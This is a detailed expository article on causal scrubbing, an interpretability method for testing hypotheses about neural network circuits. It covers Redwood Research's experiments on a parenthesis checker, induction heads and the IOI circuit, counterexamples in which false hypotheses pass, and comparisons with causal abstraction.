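The feature assigned to heads 1.0 and 2.0 was slightly wrong. These heads also detect whether a string starts with a closing parenthesis, in which case it can't be balanced. The string ")(()" passes the count test, so the hypothesis treated it as interchangeable with a balanced string, but the heads treat it as unbalanced. The team changed the feature to "equal counts, and the first parenthesis is an opening one". The loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65 and the score rose from 88% to 93%. The standard errors on the two losses were 0.04 and 0.03, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The team pointed out, however, that they couldn't have known from the 88% score that the original feature was wrong, because it agrees with the correct one on most strings.

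The team next claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 each need only the output of head 0.0 at position 1 and the identity of the first parenthesis. The algorithm could then draw these two inputs from different strings, and the score fell to 88%. As a control, the team took head 0.0's output from a random string, as if it were irrelevant to these two heads, and still recovered 84%. The claim about head 0.0 therefore added only about four points, which a reader could not have known from the 88% alone.

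The team also proposed a formula for how head 0.0 encodes the proportion. If the head attends evenly from position $i$ onwards, a fraction $p_i$ of its attention falls on opening parentheses. Its output is then a weighted average of the vectors it produces for the two characters, $h_{\text{open}}$ and $h_{\text{close}}$:

$$p_i h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\, h_{\text{close}} = \frac{h_{\text{open}} + h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

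The first term on the right is the same for every string, so only the second can carry information about the string. The team kept the second term and shuffled the rest of the head's output among strings. The loss changed only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.53, so a single direction with a simple formula was as good as the head's full output for this purpose. The team did not take this as further evidence that the head computes the right proportion for each string, because an error in the proportion would already have raised the loss in the previous test.

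Head 2.1 was harder to explain. According to the hypothesis, it needs only the result of the horizon test at each position. The scrubbed model therefore took the head's input at each position from a different string that had the same test result there. The score dropped from 93% to 77%, and the loss on balanced strings reached 3.61.

This test is unusually harsh because rare errors add up over as many as 40 independent draws. A balanced string passes at every position, and the head outputs "unbalanced" if it detects evidence of failure at any of them. If one draw in fifty contained a false alarm, for instance, a string of 40 parentheses would have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

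Some of the false alarms came from an idealisation. Head 0.0 pays a little attention to earlier positions too, so its output reflects an adjusted proportion. At position $q$ in a string of length $n$, let $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{suf}}$ be the proportions of opening parentheses before $q$ and from $q$ onwards. If the head spends a fraction $b$ of its attention on the earlier part, then

$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{pre}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{suf}}$$

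Replacing $p_{\text{suf}}$ with $p_{\text{adj}}$ in the horizon test changes the answer on some strings, but never on a string that passes the count test. In such a string, $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{suf}}$ average to 0.5 when weighted by length, so if one is above 0.5 the other is below it. The head gives the later part more weight than its share of the length, so $p_{\text{adj}}$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_{\text{suf}}$ does. The adjusted algorithm therefore still classifies every string correctly. It raised the score from 77% to 84%.

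Through scrubbing, the team also discovered that the marker at the end of the string carries some information about the last parenthesis. They swapped the input at one position at a time, looked for patterns in the strings that produced a high loss, and then added the missing detail to their hypothesis.

The final hypothesis combined the formula for head 0.0 with the adjusted horizon test. A single scrubbed run could now mix 51 different strings. The loss was 1.22 (72% recovered), close to the sum of the losses for the two halves of the explanation, 0.53 and 0.68. Redwood Research suspected that some of the shortfall came from a path the hypothesis left out, in which head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and passes that information to head 2.0. This path could also explain why head 2.0 had pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings that passed the count test.

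### A constant guess scores 87%

A model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

This is less than half the loss of the final scrubbed model. On the team's scale, the constant guess would score about 87%. One of the authors pointed out the problem in a comment after publication and apologised for leaving the comparison out of the post. The last column below recalculates the scores with the constant guess at 0%.

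| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered (0% = shuffled labels) | Loss recovered (0% = constant guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count test and horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| Same, plus a check of the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Plus the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| Plus the formula for head 0.0 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| 93% hypothesis, plus the inputs to head 2.1 by position | 0.97 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
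| Same, with adjusted proportions | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Everything combined | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |

Only the 93% hypothesis clearly does better than the constant guess. The three hypotheses at 88% have losses within one and a half standard errors of the constant guess's loss, 0.573. Every hypothesis that describes how head 2.1 gets its information does worse than the constant guess.

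The author who raised the problem still considered the explanation meaningful. The original model is extremely confident. Scrubbing largely preserves that confidence but makes some answers wrong, so the loss is very high. The author expected a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's outputs, fitted to the data, to do much better than a constant.

The accuracy figures support part of this defence. The final scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. If the model's correct answers add almost no loss, its mistakes must add about 6.8 nats each, which means that it gives the right answer a probability of roughly one in a thousand when it is wrong. If it gave the same answers with 82% confidence every time, its loss would be 0.47. That is only slightly below 0.573, and the original model's loss is nearly zero. A fitted rescaling could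 reduce the loss further by using the differences in confidence between strings.

Tao Lin, who had written the project's software, did not object in principle to evaluating models in a way that made them look worse than a constant guess. But he thought nobody else would care about the results without a much more extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

### Induction in a two-layer model

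The language model has two attention layers, each with eight heads, and no MLP layers. The team used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous-token head. They tested the model on web text, using only contexts that ended in a token from a chosen list. Induction tends to predict what follows these tokens better than the frequencies of token pairs do. The team did not check whether induction gave the right answer in any particular context.

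On this dataset the model's loss is 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the team replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text. The team scored every hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it restored. So 0% here means the loss without useful induction heads, whereas for the parenthesis checker it meant the loss with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels gave this model a loss of 5, for example, a version with its induction heads scrubbed would already score 99% on the parenthesis scale. A score of 35% on the induction scale is therefore not comparable with the 72% for the parenthesis checker, and may not be worse.

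The hypotheses were also simpler, because they specified which paths and token positions mattered but usually not what information the activations represented. The team took the important parts from the real text and the unimportant parts from one other text, which stayed the same throughout a run. The experiments were therefore a form of resampling ablation on paths, and they hardly used causal scrubbing's ability to test claims about features.

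In the textbook account of induction, the induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the model), and its keys come from the previous-token head, which always attends one position back. The team tested the claims about queries, values and keys separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
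|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average behaviour of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, with three of those heads idealised in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

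In every row, the combined score is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, the product is $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 = 0.36$. An error in one input seems to remove the same share of the induction heads' benefit regardless of what happens to the other inputs, so three explanations that each seem tolerable can be poor when combined.

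The largest error was in the queries. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, which changes a token's representation in a predictable way. The induction heads have presumably learned to use the changed version. Refinement 1 includes the average effect of these first-layer heads but ignores how their attention varies between texts. It raised the combined score from 35% to 62%.

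Refinement 2 allows for matches longer than one token. If the text contains X A B and later X A, B is a safer guess than if only A had repeated. When the team let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, the score rose to 76%.

Some of the remaining error came from three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their attention varies greatly between texts because the copies appear in different places, but their output is nearly the same as if they attended only to the current token. Refinement 3 left these heads and the previous-token head alone. It scored 91%, but was less specific about how the model works. In refinement 4, the team split the output of each of the three heads into two parts, the output it would have if it attended only to the current token and a remainder, and took the remainder from the other text. This more specific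 hypothesis scored 86%, the figure Redwood Research reported in its main post.

The introduction to the detailed results instead gives 89%, the figure for refinement 5, which appears only in an appendix. The previous-token head sometimes behaves differently, for example after an apostrophe or the word "a", or when the current token is a full stop. The team sorted positions into typical and atypical, and took the head's attention at each position from another text with a position of the same type. They knew this was partly wrong, because the head behaves differently across atypical positions, but it still improved the score by three points.

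These results refute a strict version of the textbook account, in which the two induction heads use only the embeddings and a perfect previous-token head. They don't show that the mechanism is absent. The keys alone recover 79% when the previous-token head is their only source, and the more successful hypotheses keep that path and add others to it. The team also acknowledged that these heads probably do things besides induction. The score covers everything the heads contribute on the chosen tokens, so even an accurate account of induction would score below 100% if it left out their other work. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original induction work, those researchers predicted the low score roughly correctly.

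Later work supports the more complicated account. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the two-head mechanism as the minimal way to build an induction head, and cites the scrubbing experiments as evidence that real ones match longer sequences. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger model, differ in which earlier match they prefer, and that some use the tokens before the match, as refinement 2 would suggest. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) argues that, besides copying token by token, language models have a second route that copies the meaning of a whole span of tokens.

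### The IOI circuit under stricter conditions

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, used causal scrubbing to test the paper's circuit while working at Redwood. He ran the important paths on the original sentence and all other paths on a sentence with the same template but random names. The score was the average logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the original model's. A score of 0% means the two names had equal logits on average.

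His first experiment kept the circuit's attention heads, with their separate roles for queries, keys and values, and let every MLP layer act along the circuit's paths. Wang and colleagues had not studied the MLP layers, so this matched their claim. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference, or 1.85, which made the right name about six times as probable as the wrong one. In the original paper's measurements, the right name was about 35 times as probable.

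The second experiment was more specific about how information travels. It connected the name movers to the names only through the first MLP layer, limited each earlier class of heads to specified inputs, and kept only direct connections between the heads in the circuit. This left 22% of the logit difference.

Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 percentage points in the first experiment and 64 in the second. Because Variengien used 100 sentences, the averages are uncertain by only about six points, but the variation matters for explaining individual answers. If the results follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model in the first experiment prefers the wrong name on about a fifth of the sentences. The original model did so on less than 1%.

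Mean ablation had given the same circuit a faithfulness score of 87%. Variengien offered two reasons for the difference. Resampling does more damage here than mean ablation, and causal scrubbing keeps only particular paths, whereas the earlier test kept whole heads. In the earlier test, a name mover could receive the correct output of an induction head even though the explanation included no direct connection between them, which causal scrubbing prevents. The gap between 87% and 50% therefore reflects both a more damaging replacement and a stricter claim, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

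Variengien was unsure how to interpret the scores. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but that the scores were not low enough to cast serious doubt on the IOI paper's claims. He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, although many other paths mattered too. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both the IOI paper and causal scrubbing, later called these results "mediocre" in a comment on Redwood Research's post.

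### Scores without a pass mark

Under a strict reading of causal scrubbing, a hypothesis fails if the swaps it permits lower performance by more than sampling error. Every substantial hypothesis about the parenthesis checker failed this test. Even the best had a loss of 0.30, ten standard errors above the original model's 0.0003. But the test is useless for choosing between explanations, since nearly every explanation simple enough for a person to understand leaves something out and so fails.

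Shlegeris suggested a looser standard in another comment on Redwood Research's post. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically correct if it had scored around 95%. The actual scores were lower, so he called the explanations "partially correct" and admitted that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the numbers. He considered it plausible that the explanations were good enough for use in AI alignment, but also that they were too incomplete to be of any use.

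Others have suggested higher thresholds. A figure of 99% came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the value of the field. In the comments, John Wentworth called 99% a reasonable everyday rule but thought that explanations involving a lot of information might need many more nines. Rohin Shah replied that researchers don't reach 99% with meaningfully sparse explanations, even for pieces of a model's behaviour.

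No percentage can serve as a general pass mark while the baseline varies. For the parenthesis checker, 95% on the shuffled-label scale corresponds to a loss of 0.215, which is only 62% on the scale that starts from a constant guess. Similarly, suppose a language model has a loss of 2.1 and shuffled labels give a loss of 10. An explanation with a loss of 2.6 recovers 94%, but a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also achieve 2.6, so the explanation could have missed everything that makes the larger model better.

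*Interpretability Science*, an essay on statistical methods for the field, asks how anyone can interpret a single number like loss recovered without a reference distribution to compare it with. In one small comparison from the parenthesis experiments, the hypothesis that head 0.0 informs two later heads scored 88%, and the control with a random string in its place scored 84%. The difference measures how much that one claim adds to the score, and a researcher can check whether it exceeds the sampling error. For the same reason, a researcher can prefer the 93% hypothesis to the first 88% one, because they differ in a single feature. The experiments therefore did reject hypotheses relative to alternatives, without using a fixed passing score.

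*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the properties that a circuit should have into formal statistical tests. One published circuit, for completing documentation in computer code, passed the test that checks for unnecessary parts. But removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits in the study had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

Shlegeris proposed basing the standard for an explanation on what it lets people do. Researchers could search for explanations with high scores, then check whether those explanations helped them find inputs that fool the model or distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same answer. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely on whether they can write.

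## Wrong explanations that pass: tests with known answers and formal counterexamples

Nobody knew in advance how the parenthesis checker or the induction heads worked, so a middling score could mean a poor explanation or a poor test. In March 2023, Scheurer and colleagues removed this ambiguity in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* by scrubbing short programs they had written themselves. They represented each program as a computational graph, wrote a hypothesis that described it exactly, then made the hypothesis worse and checked whether the score fell. Causal scrubbing works on any computational graph, so any failure on these programs could also occur on a neural network, though the team made no claim about how often it would.

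### Adding four digits in 24 orders

One program added four random digits in a fixed order, $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. The team wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could add the digits, and scrubbed each with 10,000 resamples. The correct order gave a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels.

Suppose we hypothesize that the first node adds $x_0$ and $x_2$. Causal scrubbing can then replace the input [4, 9, 6, 1] with [7, 2, 3, 5] at that node, because $x_0 + x_2$ is 10 in both. But the node really adds $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it outputs 9 instead of 13, and this swap alone makes the total wrong by 4. The more partial sums a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss. Exchanging $x_0$ and $x_1$ doesn't change their sum, so the 24 orders form 12 pairs of equivalent hypotheses, and the two hypotheses in each pair scored about the same.

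This is good evidence that the score can track how wrong a hypothesis is, but the conditions were favourable. The program never made a mistake, the digits were independent, and every wrong partial sum affected the answer.

Scheurer and colleagues also gave an example of how causal scrubbing, by definition, can pass a vague hypothesis. Their program checked whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for digits from 1 to 9, and the hypothesis described the whole calculation as a single node computing $x_0 > x_1$. The hypothesis had a loss of 0, against 0.49 for shuffled labels, although the program never compares the digits directly. The two formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign, so for −2 and 3 the program returns true and the hypothesis returns false. An interpretation is therefore, in the team's words, "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Splitting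 the node into the steps of the calculation would remove the problem. As a commenter pointed out, a hypothesis that describes the separate steps of quicksort would fail on a model that uses merge sort.

### Gains that cancel losses

Scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that is wrong about a program's output. In the team's simplest case, the inputs are the four pairs of bits, equally common, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ. The program returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

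Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can replace the input with any input that has the same second bit. The first bit then becomes random, and so does the program's answer.

| Input | Label | Program's output | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

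Scrubbing raises the loss on two inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other two. The scrubbed program's measured loss was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the original. The team reported this as 100% of the loss recovered, but shuffled labels also give 0.50, so the formula for that percentage divides zero by zero.

Their other example avoids this objection because the program does much better than chance. The input is three random digits followed by +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all four numbers. The program adds them correctly and then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it with the last number of a random input.

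| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

Shuffled labels gave an error of 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovered exactly 100%. The result depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the original program would have a loss of 4 and the scrubbed one $0.5 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 16 = 6$, which would expose the mistake.

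Cancellation requires a model that makes errors, because a swap can't improve an answer that is already perfect. Little cancellation was possible in the parenthesis checker, which was nearly perfect, but much more is possible in language models, which have a substantial loss on most text.

Scheurer and colleagues advised researchers to look at the loss on individual samples instead of the average, and to be careful with models that do badly on the task. Redwood Research told them that it had already begun looking at individual samples. A commenter suggested averaging the absolute change in loss. This would be 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the other, while an accurate hypothesis would give 0. Others wanted to compare the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones, but Redwood Research had rejected this because researchers would then have to explain noise. One reader answered that apparent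 noise can matter on other data. For example, a leftover memorised circuit might do no net harm on the test data and still ruin the model's answers on new data.

Chan and colleagues had published a counterexample of their own, in which a false hypothesis makes a model look better than it is. The model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. Half the rounds are easy, and a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. The other half are hard, and a right answer scores 10 points and a wrong one −20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and decline in hard ones, for an overall average of 0.25 points per round.

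The false hypothesis is that the model knows the answer in hard rounds. If the right answer in a hard round is 1, the permitted replacements are hard inputs whose right answer is 1, where the model declines, and easy inputs where it happens to guess 1. Both kinds are equally common, so the scrubbed model is right half the time and never wrong, for an average of 5 points. In easy rounds it guesses only half the time and averages 0.25 points. The overall average is about 2.6 points, ten times the real model's. A careful researcher would notice the mismatch, but in a larger hypothesis the extra points could offset those lost by leaving out a real mechanism.

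In response to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris proposed thinking of scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction that follows from a hypothesis. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. A true prediction can follow from a false hypothesis, so some false hypotheses pass. He regretted that Redwood Research had described the method as a test of hypotheses.

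### A higher score for claiming more

Redwood Research found another kind of false reassurance in the parenthesis experiments. The hypothesis about head 2.1 had scored 77% when the team replaced the head's input at each position with the input from a different string that had the same horizon-test result there. That input is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of two attention layers and two MLP layers. In two further experiments, 3c and 3d, the team made more specific claims about which of these terms mattered.

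| Experiment | Where the vector at each position comes from | Loss | Loss recovered (0% = shuffled labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | One string with the same test result | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3d | First attention layer and both MLP layers from one such string, the rest from a random string | 0.81 | 81% |
| 3c | Those three outputs from three separate such strings, the rest from a random string | 0.69 | 84% |

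Claiming more should not have improved the results. The standard errors were 0.05 or 0.06, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement in 3c, but the improvement in 3d is only about twice its standard error.

The team traced the improvement to dilution. Experiment 3a was harsh because a false alarm at a single position could change the model's answer. In 3c, each vector mixes parts from four strings, so a false alarm in one of them has less effect. Averaging reduces noise in the same way. Splitting an interference term into two equal parts and drawing each from a separate input halves the term's variance.

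Redwood Research concluded that the higher scores were not legitimate. If the terms can come from different strings, they can also all come from the same string, which gives the 77% of experiment 3a. A more specific hypothesis permits more combinations of inputs, but a random draw from this larger set can disrupt the model less than a draw from the smaller one.

### An adversary who chooses the swaps

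As a remedy, Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent choose among the permitted swaps, and it credited ARC for most of the idea. In the formal version, the opponent writes a second hypothesis, and the scrubbed run uses only the swaps that both hypotheses permit. If this changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In experiment 3c, the opponent would require all the terms at a position to come from one string, and the score would return to 77%. In the hash game, adding the mode as a feature would let only hard inputs replace hard inputs, which restores the true average of 0.25. For the XOR program, the opponent can preserve the first bit only when the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then keep their error of 1, while 00 and 10 remain interchangeable and have an average error of 0.5. The overall error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the false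 hypothesis fails.

This opponent can't expose the mistake in the sum with the offset. Whatever features the opponent adds, random draws within each group replace +1 with −1 as often as the reverse, so the gains and losses still cancel. Exposing the mistake requires a harsher opponent who chooses the replacement instead of drawing it at random. If this opponent always makes the last number +1, the error is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, averaging 3. Shlegeris at first treated choosing the worst permitted swaps as equivalent to adding an adversarial hypothesis. Another commenter pointed out that choosing the single worst swap can be more aggressive than adding any such hypothesis, and the offset example confirms this.

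Scheurer and colleagues expected a worst-case score to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is and to penalize every simplification. Another obstacle is that the opponent may want to rewrite the model in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. ARC had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Redwood Research suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, and that the problem is probably NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm solves it efficiently.

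### Causal abstraction and local consistency

Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford, whose tests include swaps that should change the answer, began publishing on the subject in 2020. Their standard is causal abstraction, which treats both the network $L$ and the explanation $H$ as causal models. It adds a translation $\tau$ that turns the network's activations into the explanation's values. The explanation is correct if, for every intervention $i$ on the network,

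$$F_H^{\tau(i)} = \tau \circ F_L^{\,i}$$

where $F$ gives the values of all the nodes in a model after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the explanation.

Checking every node after every intervention is impractical, so Geiger's group uses interchange interventions and compares only the final outputs. The earlier model, for example, answers yes if either of two digits is greater than 3. On the input (5, 1), it answers yes because of the 5. The researcher replaces node A's activation with the one it has on (2, 8), and sets the matching node in the explanation to its value on that input, "no". Node B is still computed from the 1, so the explanation's answer changes to no, and the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the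 proportion of random interventions after which the two outputs agree. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the swap changes a value in the explanation.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares both procedures with Jenner's own method, locally consistent abstractions, which learns the translation explicitly and checks the explanation one computational step at a time.

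| Method | Where it intervenes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | The treeified network only, with swaps that leave every value in the explanation unchanged | The network's average performance before and after |
| Interchange interventions | The network and the explanation, with the same source inputs | The two final outputs, run by run |
| Locally consistent abstractions | The inputs to one node at a time | That node's translated value and the value in the explanation |

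None of the three methods is the strictest in every case. Causal scrubbing always accepts the empty explanation in which every node stores the whole input. The other two methods reject it because it never computes an answer that could match the network's output.

Scrubbing is better than local consistency at rejecting an explanation that leaves out a duplicate mechanism. If a network computes the same thing twice and averages the results, local consistency will often accept an explanation that mentions only one copy. Scrubbing fills the other copy with values from a random input, and performance drops. Local consistency is better at rejecting an invented mechanism that never affects the output, because it checks the node where the mechanism appears. Scrubbing and interchange interventions both accept such a mechanism because they check only the final output.

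Early versions of the Stanford method changed one node at a time, and Jenner and colleagues constructed a false explanation that passes this weaker test but fails causal scrubbing. The network has five copies of a circuit that checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority result. The explanation claims that two copies check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, and that the output is yes if at least four of the five checks pass. Changing any one node never alters the output of the network or the explanation, so single-node interchange interventions find no difference between them.

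Causal scrubbing changes all five copies at once. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, so that the correct answer is yes a third of the time. When the reference input is 7, scrubbing runs the first two copies on 7 or 18 and the next two on 1 or 7, so each of these four outputs yes half the time. The fifth must run on 7 and outputs yes. The majority is therefore yes when at least two of the other four output yes, which happens with probability 11/16. On 1 and 18 the scrubbed network always outputs no, so the overall rate of yes falls from 16/48 to 11/48. Later versions of the Stanford method change several nodes together and also reject the explanation.

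The three methods also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the method that measures local errors finds only tiny ones. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations no longer resemble each other, and under the other two methods the explanation counts as completely wrong.

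### Lenient on vague claims, hard on detailed ones

A 2024 review ranked causal scrubbing as the most permissive of these three methods, yet people who used it complained that it was too strict. The two judgements concern different hypotheses. Scrubbing makes all the swaps a hypothesis permits at once, so it tests a detailed hypothesis, which usually permits many swaps, more severely than a vague one, which permits few. Treeification makes the test stricter still because it can mix more inputs in one run than interventions on the original graph can. Small inaccuracies then compound, as they did for the induction heads.

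Shlegeris had little sympathy for the complaint. Almost every interpretability hypothesis implies that certain swaps are harmless, and he did not see how such a hypothesis could be true if those swaps did harm. He made an exception for middling scores. Causal abstraction has a similar difficulty with partial success. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a "hard" equivalence that either holds or doesn't, which makes imperfect explanations difficult to reason about.

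A researcher can therefore often raise a scrubbing score just by claiming less. Redwood Research considered limiting how much randomness a hypothesis may remove from the scrubbed inputs, so that every feature a researcher preserved would use up part of the limit, but it never settled on a rule.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations may pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to test nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They ran every possible circuit from this network on its own and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that matched its activations, and found about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

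They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

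These figures don't apply directly to causal scrubbing, because running a circuit by itself tests only its final answers. Many of the 45,543 labellings might fail scrubbing. The 159 matches passed a demanding causal test without error, which makes them more worrying. Méloux and colleagues thought that preferring the simplest explanation would not settle which one is right, since a rival may be only one node larger. They suggested that researchers could accept an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it.

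*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) later looked for the same problem in pre-trained language models from three families, testing every subset of particular groups of neurons on natural-language questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The choice of ablation method also mattered, because zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

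Researchers can also choose how to match activations to an explanation's values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues write in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the chosen alignment between the two. Their method uses gradient descent to search for this alignment. It learns a rotation of a layer's activation space, then swaps some of the rotated coordinates between inputs. Because a rotation is linear, the search assumes that the network stores each variable along particular directions.

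*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and proved that, under fairly weak conditions, an arbitrarily complicated alignment can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that, in every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output has some activation that leads to it. A sufficiently powerful alignment can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and write in an activation that produces that output.

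Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be learned. They tried to align Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for the IOI task whose only internal variable is the order in which the names appear. Using a small reversible neural network as the alignment, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and it broadly followed the model's progress on the task. Linear alignments therefore seem to reveal something about the network, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated an alignment to allow.

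Causal scrubbing's rewriting rule gives researchers the same freedom that a learned alignment would. They can apply any reversible function to an activation and then undo it without changing the model's output. They can then treat the parts of the transformed activation as separate nodes and claim that only one of them matters.

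## Why few researchers used it: testimony and the record of use

In December 2022, Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to be "a big part" of its future interpretability work. A few months later the team stopped doing interpretability research, and hardly anyone elsewhere took up the method. Most public explanations for this come from the people who developed the method. Researchers who never tried it had little reason to write about why, so the developers' accounts are worth checking against what other people did.

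### Shlegeris's review

Buck Shlegeris gave the fullest explanation in a comment under Redwood's original post on LessWrong. He probably wrote it in December 2023 or January 2024, since it links to a dialogue from 1 December 2023 and the forum asks readers at the end of each year to reassess posts from the year before.

He still thought that the score was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, and thought they had influenced few people outside Redwood. He suspected three reasons why nobody had built on the work:

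- The method is "moderately annoying" to implement.
- It makes researchers' explanations look bad, so they have little incentive to get it working. He thought the explanations looked bad because they really were unimpressive.
- Interpretability researchers didn't focus much on whether their explanations were faithful, and Redwood had not convinced many of them that a low score meant an explanation was importantly wrong.

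Redwood was partly responsible for that failure to convince people. In an earlier comment, from 2023, Shlegeris wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." When the first scores came in around November 2022, he thought they showed that the explanations were "seriously, problematically incomplete". A few months later he was much more agnostic, and he credited Tao Lin and others with pressing him on the point. If the method's inventors couldn't tell whether 50% was a good score, other researchers had no strong reason to give up an explanation that scored 50%.

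Lawrence Chan, another co-author, agreed that low scores were part of the reason few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. But he replied that people had used it on many toy models "to a decent level of success", and gave examples.

### Documented runs

Chan's most informative example was his own. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number, much as a clock does with hours. They concluded that it turns each number into angles and combines them with trigonometric identities such as

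$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

for a few values of the frequency $w$. To check this, they set the key frequencies to zero, which greatly increased the loss, and then did the same to randomly chosen other frequencies, which had no effect. Chan wrote his own causal scrubbing code to test the explanation more strictly and found that it "held up quite well". He had also tested explanations of networks trained on a more general version of the task, called group composition, but his comment gives no result for them.

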